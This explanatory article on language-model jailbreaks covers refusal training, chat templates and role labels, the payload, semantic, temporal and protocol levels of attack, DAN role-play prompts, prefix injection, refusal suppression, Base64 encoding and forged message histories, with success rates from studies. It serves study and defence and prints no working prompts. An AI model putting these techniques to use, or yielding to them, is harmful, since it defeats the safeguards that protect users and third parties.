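# How jailbreak attacks on language models changed: from adversarial noise and clever phrasing to semantic, multi-turn and protocol-level attacks

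## What is a jailbreak, and what does a chat model read?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output, or take actions, that its developer built safeguards to prevent. The name comes from mobile phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Some jailbreaks put a forbidden request inside a story, some are strings of apparent gibberish, and some are long conversations in which no single message looks wrong. How much harm a jailbreak does depends on what the model can access. A chatbot on its own can only produce text, but Kumari points out in *Explained* that a model with access to a company's databases and tools may take actions with them.

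Whether a trick counts as a jailbreak depends on which rule it breaks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, does not include prompts that get Claude to recite its standing instructions on its scale of cyber jailbreaks, because they pose no security risk and the company publishes those instructions. In a less clear case, a hacker claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

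An account published in 2025 describes attacks as moving from a prompt's words to its meaning, then to the course of a conversation, and then to the format that carries the messages. All four are part of what a model receives in a chat, but most chat windows show only some of them.

### How a model learns to refuse

Before a language model reads text, software cuts it into tokens (a word, part of a word, a digit, a punctuation mark) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." is eight tokens, two of which are single spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks an entry, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

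Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well continue with more questions. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant and to refuse some requests.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

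$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the wanted answer, and π is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to the answer's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. The formula has no term for harm, so the developer mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals. Training on this mix makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 finding that refusals making up about 5% of the data are often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. But that figure is for toxic prompts in general, and an attacker will keep rewriting a prompt until it gets an unsafe response.

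The second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, people compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The paper aimed to make models follow instructions, but the method can also train them to refuse. If raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. The same process therefore trains the model both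 to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and many jailbreaks use the first tendency against the second.

Refusal training is still the usual approach, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), but developers have begun to move away from outright refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method behind GPT-5, in which the reward rises with the answer's helpfulness and falls in proportion to the severity of any unsafe output. The reward depends more on what the model writes than on what the user seems to want. A model trained this way can answer the harmless part of a potentially harmful question.

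Either version adjusts the model's probabilities. The model has no list of forbidden topics to check a request against. A jailbreak is a sequence of tokens after which a refusal is no longer the likely continuation.

That is one reason developers add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for forbidden content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers smaller than the main model that run during a conversation and block the response when they detect a dangerous request or output. An attacker then has to get past both systems, and wording that works on one may not work on the other. According to Kumari, Anthropic reported that the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts fell from 86% to 4.4% with its Constitutional Classifiers.

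Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only something harmless. It calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

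### From a list of messages to one sequence

Programs send a model a list of messages through an interface called an API. Each message has content and a role, a label that identifies its source. OpenAI's guide to the "harmony" format of the gpt-oss models lists five roles in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer is whoever built the application, the assistant is the model, and tool messages contain the results of actions such as a web search.

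Before the model reads this list, a chat template, which is a rule for writing the labelled messages out in a row, turns it into a single token sequence. In the guide's example, a user asks for 2 + 2 and then for 9 / 2. Leaving aside any system or developer message, the first request contains one message, with the role "user". The template uses special tokens, which are reserved tokens that mark where a message or role begins or ends. It writes a special token, the word "user", a special token that closes the header, the question, and a special token that ends the message. It then opens a second message, writes the word "assistant", and stops. The model continues from there with some brief working, which the format keeps in a separate channel, then the answer "2 + 2 = 4.", and finally a special token at which the software stops generating.

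When the user asks the second question, the program sends the first question, the model's answer and the new question as three messages. The template writes them out in order, without the working, and again ends by opening a message labelled "assistant". The model therefore reads a single sequence that starts with the first question. Its earlier answer is input like the rest of the text, and nothing in the tokens proves that the model wrote it.

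The role labels are tokens as well. In a sample of model output that OpenAI prints as token numbers, the label "assistant" is a single token, 173781, which sits between two special tokens but is not one itself. A role has its effect because the model saw that label in that position throughout its training. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, whose software runs many open models, describes two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers. Either model would do drastically worse with the other's markers. If the template leaves out the opening of the assistant's message, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

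The order of authority has the same basis, and models do not reliably follow it. OpenAI's guide puts tool messages at the bottom, but models sometimes treat tool definitions and results as more authoritative than the user's messages, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI.

The client can sometimes write the end of the sequence too. In an ordinary request, the template ends with an empty assistant message for the model to fill. Some APIs also accept a prefill, which is text the client supplies as the start of the model's answer and the model then continues. Prefills have routine, legitimate uses. Hugging Face starts the answer with the first characters of a data record so that the model completes the record without introductory text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* starts it with an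 opening bracket so that the next token is the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

Providers differ in where they keep the history between turns. Anthropic's API is stateless by default: the server keeps no history, so the client resends the whole conversation with each request. Anthropic says that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, and developers can use this to show the model an invented example of a good answer. With OpenAI, the client can either resend everything or name an earlier response and let the server fetch the conversation. Even then, OpenAI bills the earlier tokens as input because the model reads them again. Google's newer API stores the history on its servers by default but still lets the client send it in full. Anthropic is also testing server storage, in threads that expire five minutes after the last request. Storing a conversation on the server makes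 it harder to tamper with, but only for clients that use this option, and all three companies still accept a history written by the client.

A user typing into a chat window controls only the latest message, but a programmer with an API key may control nearly everything in the sequence. Timm and colleagues count five places where an attacker can put text: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model gives more weight than the user's messages), the message history, the user prompt, the tools, and follow-up messages sent after the model answers.

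### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks whom, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's safeguards. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and these override what the user or developer asked. The user is then the victim and may never learn of the attack.

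Suppose a recipe site hides a line in its pages telling any AI assistant to recommend one brand of flour. A user asks an assistant to summarise the recipe, and the summary praises the flour. This is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, since the model would recommend flour to anyone who asked. A user who talks a model into giving an answer it was trained to refuse has jailbroken it without an injection. An attack is both when the hidden text asks for something forbidden, because the text has to reach the model and also get past its refusal.

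In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of a longer attack. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context. Jailbreaking then makes the model willing to do things that it can do but has learned to withhold, which corresponds to privilege escalation in an ordinary break-in. They admit that the boundary is often ill-defined, partly because of an older usage, from September 2022, in which a user who told a chatbot to disregard its developer's instructions was also performing a "direct" prompt injection. The hidden kind, "indirect" injection, followed in 2023. Direct injection overlaps so heavily with jailbreaking that the term "prompt injection" is more useful when it covers only the hidden kind.

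Both attacks are possible partly because a chat model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens. The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. A chat model has no second channel, so instructions and data arrive together, separated only by markers whose meaning the model learned in training.

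### Access and success

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attack needs the model's weights and gradients, which the attacker uses to calculate how a small change to the input would shift the probability of each output token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A black-box attack only requires sending inputs and seeing outputs, which is all a paying customer of a closed model can do.

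An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works on another. This lets an attacker develop an attack on a downloaded model and then try it on a closed one. The idea behind an attack can also remain useful after its exact wording stops working. Timm and colleagues collected jailbreaks from papers, code repositories and online forums, and mostly rewrote them before testing because providers patch widely circulated prompts. They found the underlying mechanism much more useful than the published text.

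Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtained the forbidden output. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded may be a person, a rule or another model. Published rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the judge and on how many tries the attacker had.

A universal jailbreak is one method that works for most forbidden requests in a domain. It worries developers more than a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only one behaviour, so an attacker has to start again for the next. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of the domains they test. Anthropic uses the term for a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities" and sets no threshold, so a jailbreak that meets the 75% threshold could still fall short of Anthropic's description.

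## What are the four levels of attack, and who proposed them?

Duan and Qian (2025) proposed the four levels in one paragraph of *Trojan Horse Prompting*, a September 2025 preprint. The paragraph introduces their own attack, in which the attacker forges the model's earlier replies. They claim a higher success rate than older methods but give no figures. By their account, early attacks relied on adversarial noise or clever phrasing, and later ones manipulated meaning through metaphors or ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Multi-turn attacks then used the course of a conversation, and the newest attack uses the API's role labels.

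Duan and Qian describe the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can try to influence, as "migrating" from a payload level and a semantic level to a protocol level. They describe multi-turn attacks as using "temporal dynamics" and don't call them a level, but these attacks fit the same pattern, and counting them as a temporal level makes four. The order is only loosely chronological, since the metaphor paper they cite is from 2025 and the multi-turn paper is from 2024.

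Duan and Qian compare the change to one in web security. Web developers first had to stop SQL injection through form fields, and later had to validate whole sessions too. When a visitor logs in, the site gives the browser a token, which the browser sends back with every later request so that the server recognises the visitor. An attacker with a stolen or forged token can act as that visitor without typing anything suspicious. Duan and Qian liken a chat model to a site that checks passwords carefully at login and then trusts every request that follows. Training the model to refuse harmful user messages corresponds to the login check, and they see no comparable check on the conversation history.

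The comparison suggests a fix. A web server can check a session token because it issued the token. A provider that accepts whatever history the client sends has no original to compare it with, so to detect changes it would have to store the conversation itself or sign each reply cryptographically.

The form-field part of the comparison is weaker, because a chat model has no separate channel for data. *SoK*, a systematic study of prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), reports that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said since late 2025 that defenders can contain prompt injection but not solve it. Chat model developers therefore have to start on the session problem while the form-field problem is still unsolved.

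### What an attacker changes at each level

Duan and Qian write the history that a client sends to the API as an ordered list of messages. Slightly simplified, it is

$$H = [(r_1, p_1), (r_2, p_2), \dots, (r_n, p_n)]$$

where each r is a role and each p is the content under that role. Payload-level and semantic-level attacks both change the last p, which is the user's latest message. A temporal-level attack spreads over several messages, all of which the user really sends. A protocol-level attack changes the roles themselves, or puts content under a role that the attacker does not hold.

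So the payload and semantic levels share a location. What separates them is how much a defence has to understand when it looks there.

| Level | What the attacker changes | What a defence must inspect | Which assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | The particular words or characters of a prompt | The raw text, including strings that no person would write | A refusal learned on ordinary wording will survive odd wording |
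| Semantic | The way the prompt expresses its request: framing, metaphor, language or encoding | The meaning, after any decoding or translation | If the model can understand a request, it can also recognise it as one to refuse |
| Temporal | How the request is divided and ordered over several turns | The whole conversation and where it is heading | If every message is acceptable, so is the conversation |
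| Protocol | Roles, message history, boundary markers or tool calls | Where each part of the sequence came from | The labels and the history are a true record of who wrote what |

Suppose a publisher's reading assistant can answer questions about a detective novel but has been trained never to reveal the ending. If a reader asks who the murderer is, it refuses.

At the payload level, the reader asks the same question but adds a string of meaningless characters, found by an automated search, that makes a refusal less likely. At the semantic level, the reader asks for a fable about a fox, a heron and a badger who meet the same fates as the three suspects. At the temporal level, the reader asks a series of questions that would each be ordinary in a book club: who appears in the first chapter, then who is still around in the last one, then how the others feel about whoever is missing. At the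 protocol level, a programmer with an API key edits the history so that the assistant seems to have agreed, two turns ago, to discuss the ending, then sends a short message asking it to go on.

A filter for gibberish would catch only the meaningless string. A filter that checks the meaning of the latest message might recognise the fable as a question about the ending, but it would have little reason to flag the book-club questions or the request to go on. A check on the assistant's answers would catch the murderer's name however the reader got it, but it might well pass the fable, because the answer is disguised too. The levels sort attacks by their input, so they are a poor guide to what an output check will miss.

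### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Researchers have not settled on a classification. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier schemes for jailbreaks and prompt injections, containing 1,488 categories in total, and found them organised by the attacker's goal, the route into the model, the access required and much else. Even Duan and Qian don't use their own levels when they review earlier work. They sort it into attacks on the user's latest message, attacks through images, and attacks that use the conversation. Meaningless suffixes and metaphors both belong to the first group, as the notation above suggests.

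One common approach is to classify attacks by how the attacker produced the prompt. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 methods by whether they alter the forbidden question and, if so, how. Its six categories are prompts that people wrote and shared online, obfuscation, heuristic search that starts from known jailbreaks, refinement from feedback, a fine-tuned attack model, and changes to the target's generation settings. GCG, which uses gradients to find a meaningless suffix, is in the feedback category with PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a fluent prompt according to a judge's scores. The four-level account separates the two, which seems right for a defender, since a filter for gibberish is unlikely to stop PAIR's fluent prompts.

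But grouping attacks by method shows differences that the four levels don't. In tests on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, Chu and colleagues found that prompts from heuristic search usually worked well and transferred between models, yet even lightweight guard models blocked them completely. These prompts all came from known jailbreaks and looked alike. The four levels also have no place for attacks on generation settings, in which the attacker leaves the question as it is and changes only the rules by which the software picks each token.

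Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) build on this scheme in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a review now extended to 2026, but they sort attacks into six rather different families. Their "human-crafted semantic attacks" include ciphers, ASCII art, gradual escalation over several turns and invented examples of compliance, and so combine much of what the four-level account tries to separate. Another family covers attacks that an AI system conducts on its own, such as a reasoning model persuading another model over several turns. The four-level account classes that attack as temporal, whether a person or a model conducts it. None of the six families is specifically for role labels or message format.

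Other researchers sort attacks by why they work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three causes and a mixed category. Mismatched generalization means the model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered. Competing objectives means that training to follow instructions outweighs training to refuse. The third cause is a lack of robustness to adversarial input.

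In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng group 43 attack methods by which of four weaknesses they exploit. Two come from training, which covers some kinds of input thinly and gives the model human habits, such as deference to authority, that an attacker can use. The other two appear when the model runs. Its attention is limited, so long or cluttered input can draw it away from the harmful part, and it continues from the text so far without going back to judge it.

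They match each weakness to repairs: safety training in more languages and domains, training on role-play and appeals to authority, splitting up long inputs, and checks during or after generation. This helps someone deciding what to fix more directly than the four levels do, but the labels are harder to assign. All three authors labelled every method separately, then settled their differences by discussion, and they assigned most methods more than one weakness. They concede that nobody can yet measure how much each weakness contributes to an attack's success.

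One of the correlations Zhou and colleagues report is relevant to the payload level. Attacks that use white-box access to steer the opening of the answer tend to have garbled prompts (r = 0.57), which they attribute to the search process rather than the attacker's choice. If they are right, the garbling is a by-product of using gradients, though the sample is small and many of the methods build on one another.

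Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, also describe a progression, but in theirs it is the target that changes: from chatbots to multimodal models, which take images or audio as well as text, and then to agents, which act through tools. They write an attack on a text model as a search for the input that makes a chosen output most probable:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x P\big(M(x) = y_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

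M is the model and y is the output the attacker wants. For a multimodal model, x also includes images and video. For an agent, the attacker cares about the action. In their example, a user asks for 20 apples and the agent puts 10 bananas in the cart. This scheme groups noise, metaphor and step-by-step questioning together as attacks on a model in use. The two progressions can also differ on which attacks count as new. A picture of a typed word is a later kind of attack by Mao and colleagues' measure, but like ASCII art, it hides the word from a filter that reads only text.

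Damianakis and Psounis propose sorting prompt injections by which part of the text the attacker changes while the request stays the same. The six parts are the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the response. They deliberately leave out the division into turns, so they have in effect no temporal level and classify a slow escalation as social engineering spread over several messages.

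### Ciphers and invented dialogue

The schemes disagree most visibly over attacks that look like one thing to a filter and another to the model.

| Scheme | Request in cipher | Meaningless suffix | Invented dialogue inside one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels | Semantic | Payload | Unclear |
| Chu and colleagues | Obfuscation | Feedback | Not among the 17 methods |
| Peng and colleagues | Human-crafted semantic | Optimization | Human-crafted semantic |
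| Zhou and colleagues | Thin coverage, limited attention | Human habits, no looking back | Human habits, limited attention, sometimes thin coverage |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Structural spoofing (false source) |

A cipher changes every character but keeps the meaning, so it can be classed as a payload attack based on what the attacker types or as a semantic attack based on the meaning the model decodes. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) had already proposed a finer scale, taken from linguistics, that runs from spelling through vocabulary and grammar to meaning and use in context. A cipher would presumably sit at the spelling end.

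Attacks are better classified by the defense that works against them than by how they look. Once a filter decodes a cipher, it can block the result as an ordinary forbidden request. Decoding doesn't help against a meaningless suffix, because the suffix contains no hidden message. This is a reason to classify ciphers as semantic attacks, separate from suffixes. Damianakis and Psounis put both under obfuscation, so they have to list decoding and filters for improbable text as separate countermeasures to a single class.

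Researchers also disagree about how to classify translation. Chu and colleagues put a question in Zulu in the same category as one in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Peng and colleagues say they follow the same principle, but they class ciphers as human-crafted attacks and put translation in a separate cross-lingual family.

Invented dialogue is harder to classify. Suppose our reader pastes into a single message a made-up transcript in which an assistant gives away the endings of five other novels, and then asks about this one. The API correctly labels the whole message as the user's, so no role has been forged. Duan and Qian define protocol attacks by the API's role attribute, so this isn't one by their definition. Damianakis and Psounis nevertheless group such a transcript with fake role tags and counterfeit tool results, because text formatted like a conversation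 can carry the authority of a real one.

These attacks also need different defenses. A provider that keeps its own copy of the conversation can reject a forged history. It can't reject a pasted transcript this way, because the user really did send it, so the model would have to learn that a dialogue inside a user's message is not its own earlier conversation. If the transcript also imitates the special tokens that separate messages, the attack moves closer to the protocol level, and the software that builds the token sequence can help by never encoding typed text as real special tokens.

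Many attacks need more than one label, so the four levels work better as labels that can be combined than as exclusive categories. For example, an attacker can put an encoded request inside a fake role tag. When Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks, the median template used two of their six classes, and only 38% used one.

The same labelling gives some support to the claim that researchers had neglected the message format. Only 8 of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis describe in detail have a category for structural spoofing. Yet it appeared in 76% of a sample of templates from a competition in which people wrote injections against a defended email assistant, compared with 35% of the benchmark templates. The competition templates are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, and they come from a single competition in which most submissions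 failed, so the 76% shows what attackers tried but is little evidence of what worked.

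## How did the first hand-written jailbreaks work?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of that day, users had found several ways past its refusals, according to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that collected them. On 4 December, the programmer Simon Willison noted that people were calling this "jailbreaking", which he thought was subtly different from prompt injection.

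Many of the early prompts used role-play. In an example from Fortune (2023), a chatbot might explain how to pick a lock if the user first told it to play an evil confidant. The best-known character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a 22-year-old college student who had seen other users make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal and a teenage "mean girl". He told ChatGPT to play a second AI that had no rules, asked that character his questions, and posted the result on Reddit in December. Much of DAN's output was silly, such as a prediction of the exact minute of the technological singularity, but users also got it to write racist and violent text.

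DAN showed that a model trained to refuse in its own voice may not refuse when playing a character. By the definitions given earlier, it is a semantic-level attack because it changes how a request is framed. It came months before the optimised suffixes that count as payload attacks on chatbots.

Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They reworded it until it worked again and numbered the versions. DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February 2023, gave the character 35 "tokens" (points in a game, unrelated to the tokens a model reads) and took some away for every refusal. Under the prompt's rules, the character would cease to exist when it had none left. Users could not carry out this threat, but it worked anyway. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist, told the Post that the model was only producing likely text, and the likely reply to a death threat is to give in.

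Two more versions of DAN followed on 7 February, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. By then ChatGPT would accept the role but still refuse some requests "even as DAN". OpenAI was updating the model weekly but declined to comment on DAN, so the main evidence that it patched particular prompts is that they stopped working.

### Prompts in the wild

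Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied how such prompts spread. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405 had been marked as jailbreaks by the people sharing them. A jailbreak averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Most resembled the harmless role-play prompts that people use for games and stories, so they are hard to filter by meaning without also blocking the harmless ones.

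Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families circulated for 208 days on average, and the basic DAN family for 276, from 8 January to 11 October 2023. These figures measure how long people kept sharing a prompt, which may differ from how long it worked. They can also be too short, since the first DAN post appeared in December 2022, before the family's recorded start.

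Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted, reviewed the questions by hand, and combined them with five jailbreak prompts from each large family. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate rose from 41% without a jailbreak to 69% with one, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. GPT-4 was no more resistant, with corresponding rates of 44%, 69% and 99.9%. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both models, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

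The averages combine topics with very different results. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. It answered 97% of questions about political lobbying when asked directly, and the jailbreaks lowered the rate to 90%, because some of the characters the model played were written so narrowly that it declined to answer.

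The prompts worked about as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. On the November version, their average success fell from 67% to 10%, while the rate for questions asked directly stayed at about 41%. This suggests that OpenAI targeted the prompts without changing the model's general willingness to answer. The November version refused to say what 1 + 1 is when one of the blocked prompts came before the question. The fix apparently depended on the wording of known jailbreaks, and paraphrasing them restored much of their success.

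### Two ways for safety training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that such prompts work for two reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which later classifications adopted.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would go strongly against the first two. Take the publisher's reading assistant again, which must not reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader tells it to begin its answer with a cheerful promise to help and then to name the murderer. Opening cheerfully is a harmless instruction, so the model follows it. The probability of the whole answer y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens,

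$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the cheerful opening is now part of $y_{<t}$ for every token that follows. In the text the model learned from, people who have just promised to help rarely refuse in the next sentence. A refusal that was likely at the first token is unlikely by the tenth. Wei and colleagues call this prefix injection. It differs from a prefill in that the model writes the opening itself.

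In refusal suppression, the attacker instead sets style rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and the words that usually start a refusal. The model follows these rules as it would any others, so it becomes less likely to begin with a refusal and more likely to begin with an answer. Once it has begun an answer, it is far more likely to continue than to break off. DAN combined the two methods, with a dense set of instructions for the character and a fixed label that every answer had to start with.

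Mismatched generalization arises because a model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers. Suppose the reader writes the question about the murderer in Base64 and asks for the answer in Base64 too. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 from its training text to follow instructions in it, but its safety training probably contained few if any encoded requests to refuse. Later attacks apply the same idea to invented ciphers and to translation.

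Wei and colleagues checked each explanation by changing one part of the attack. When they replaced the cheerful opening with "Hello!", success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the style rules, telling the model to consider apologising, success fell from 25% to zero. Encoding only the question worked 9% of the time and encoding only the answer worked 6% of the time, compared with 34% for encoding both. This suggests that the model's half-written answer also affects whether it refuses, so answering in plain English gives it a second chance to stop.

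### The test on GPT-4 and Claude

The main experiment used 32 harmful requests taken from, or closely based on, those OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on each request, including a control that sent it unchanged, and labelled the outputs by hand. An answer counted as a success if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate. Each request accounts for about three percentage points of a method's success rate.

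| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Usual refusal phrases forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| The three above combined | 56% | 66% |
| Those three plus constraints on style, content and format | 94% | 81% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

No simple method got past GPT-4 or Claude on most requests, but combinations of methods did. These combinations also worked on 317 further requests, which GPT-4 had generated and the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of them against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude.

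The Claude column shows the effect of targeted safety training. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. Of four popular prompts from the sharing site Jailbreak Chat, three never worked on Claude and one worked on 9% of requests. Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add 1 and 1. But the training covered only role-play, and the combined attacks worked without it.

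Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak as something done through the chat window, and ruled out changing the system prompt or the message history. They made one exception, for comparison, and put the "evil confidant" prompt in GPT-4's system prompt. It succeeded there on 53% of the requests, but never worked as a user message. The text was the same in both cases, so the role label, which is part of the message format, already made a large difference in 2023.

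### Why a larger model would not be enough

Wei and colleagues argue that neither failure will disappear just because models grow. For competing objectives they point to the training objective of InstructGPT, which in outline is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first term is the score from the reward model, which favours refusing harmful requests. The second penalises drift from π₀, the model before this stage of training, and the third rewards still predicting ordinary text z. The weights β and γ set how much safety the developer will trade for the other two goals, and the same trade-off applies to a larger model trained on the same objective.

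Mismatched generalization may get worse with scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model, couldn't reliably read Base64, so the attack succeeded on 3% of requests and 91% of the outputs were too unclear to classify. GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it vulnerable to the attack. Safety training has to cover each new skill of this kind.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differed in training as well as size, and the role-play prompts worked better on the smaller one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, where AIM succeeded on 97% of requests. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the companies' training data, and they acknowledge that their evidence for the two causes is indirect.

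"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. Anthropic later built guard classifiers that are smaller than the models they screen and still stop most attacks in the company's own tests. A guard may therefore only need to recognise whatever forms of input the model can read, without matching its other abilities.

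### The same prompts in 2025 and 2026

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models, using 1,239 harmful requests and another language model as judge. AIM was three years old by then but still among the three most successful on average. The best prompts raised average success to about 73%.

That sounds worse than it is, because the models answered 44% of the requests with no jailbreak. Many of the requests were phrased in technical jargon that hid their purpose, and several of the models were small. On gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, the usual top prompts succeeded only about 6% of the time. But when Shukla and colleagues let an algorithm learn by trial which of the 70 prompts suited that model, success rose to 49%. OpenAI's training had protected the model against the famous prompts much better than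 against the rest of the list.

Resistance also varies between developers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hand-written attacks than GPT-4 Turbo. In *ForgeDAN* (2025), fixed DAN prompts did clearly worse overall than prompts produced by an evolutionary search. The fixed prompts' 41% success rate on one 13-billion-parameter model was among their better results.

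Figures for the leading closed models are scarcer. Shukla and colleagues left them out of the main test because of cost, but in a small trial on xAI's Grok, choices learned on a Llama model succeeded 21% of the time. OpenAI runs its own test, which inserts known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. GPT-5 scored about the same as the older o3 and GPT-4o on this test, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, yet several research groups reported jailbreaking GPT-5 after its release in August 2025. A good score against known prompts is therefore weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim covers jailbreaks of every kind, not the early prompts specifically.

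People still write persona prompts. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) analyses one for Claude that circulates on a forum with 37,000 weekly visitors. The prompt's writer says that DAN-style prompts did not work on Claude, so he gave his character a long backstory and a romantic attachment to the user. He posts examples as evidence but gives no success rates. For Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model he targets, he now bases his prompts on a forged policy instead of a persona.

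## How does meaningless text make a model comply?

Payload-level attacks came to language models from image recognition. By 2014 researchers had shown that a tiny change to a picture can make an image classifier give a different answer. They called the altered picture an adversarial example. A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to adjust every pixel slightly so that a chosen wrong answer becomes more likely. Each adjustment is too small to see, but their combined effect can change the classifier's answer. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that one to five gradient calculations can produce a working attack.

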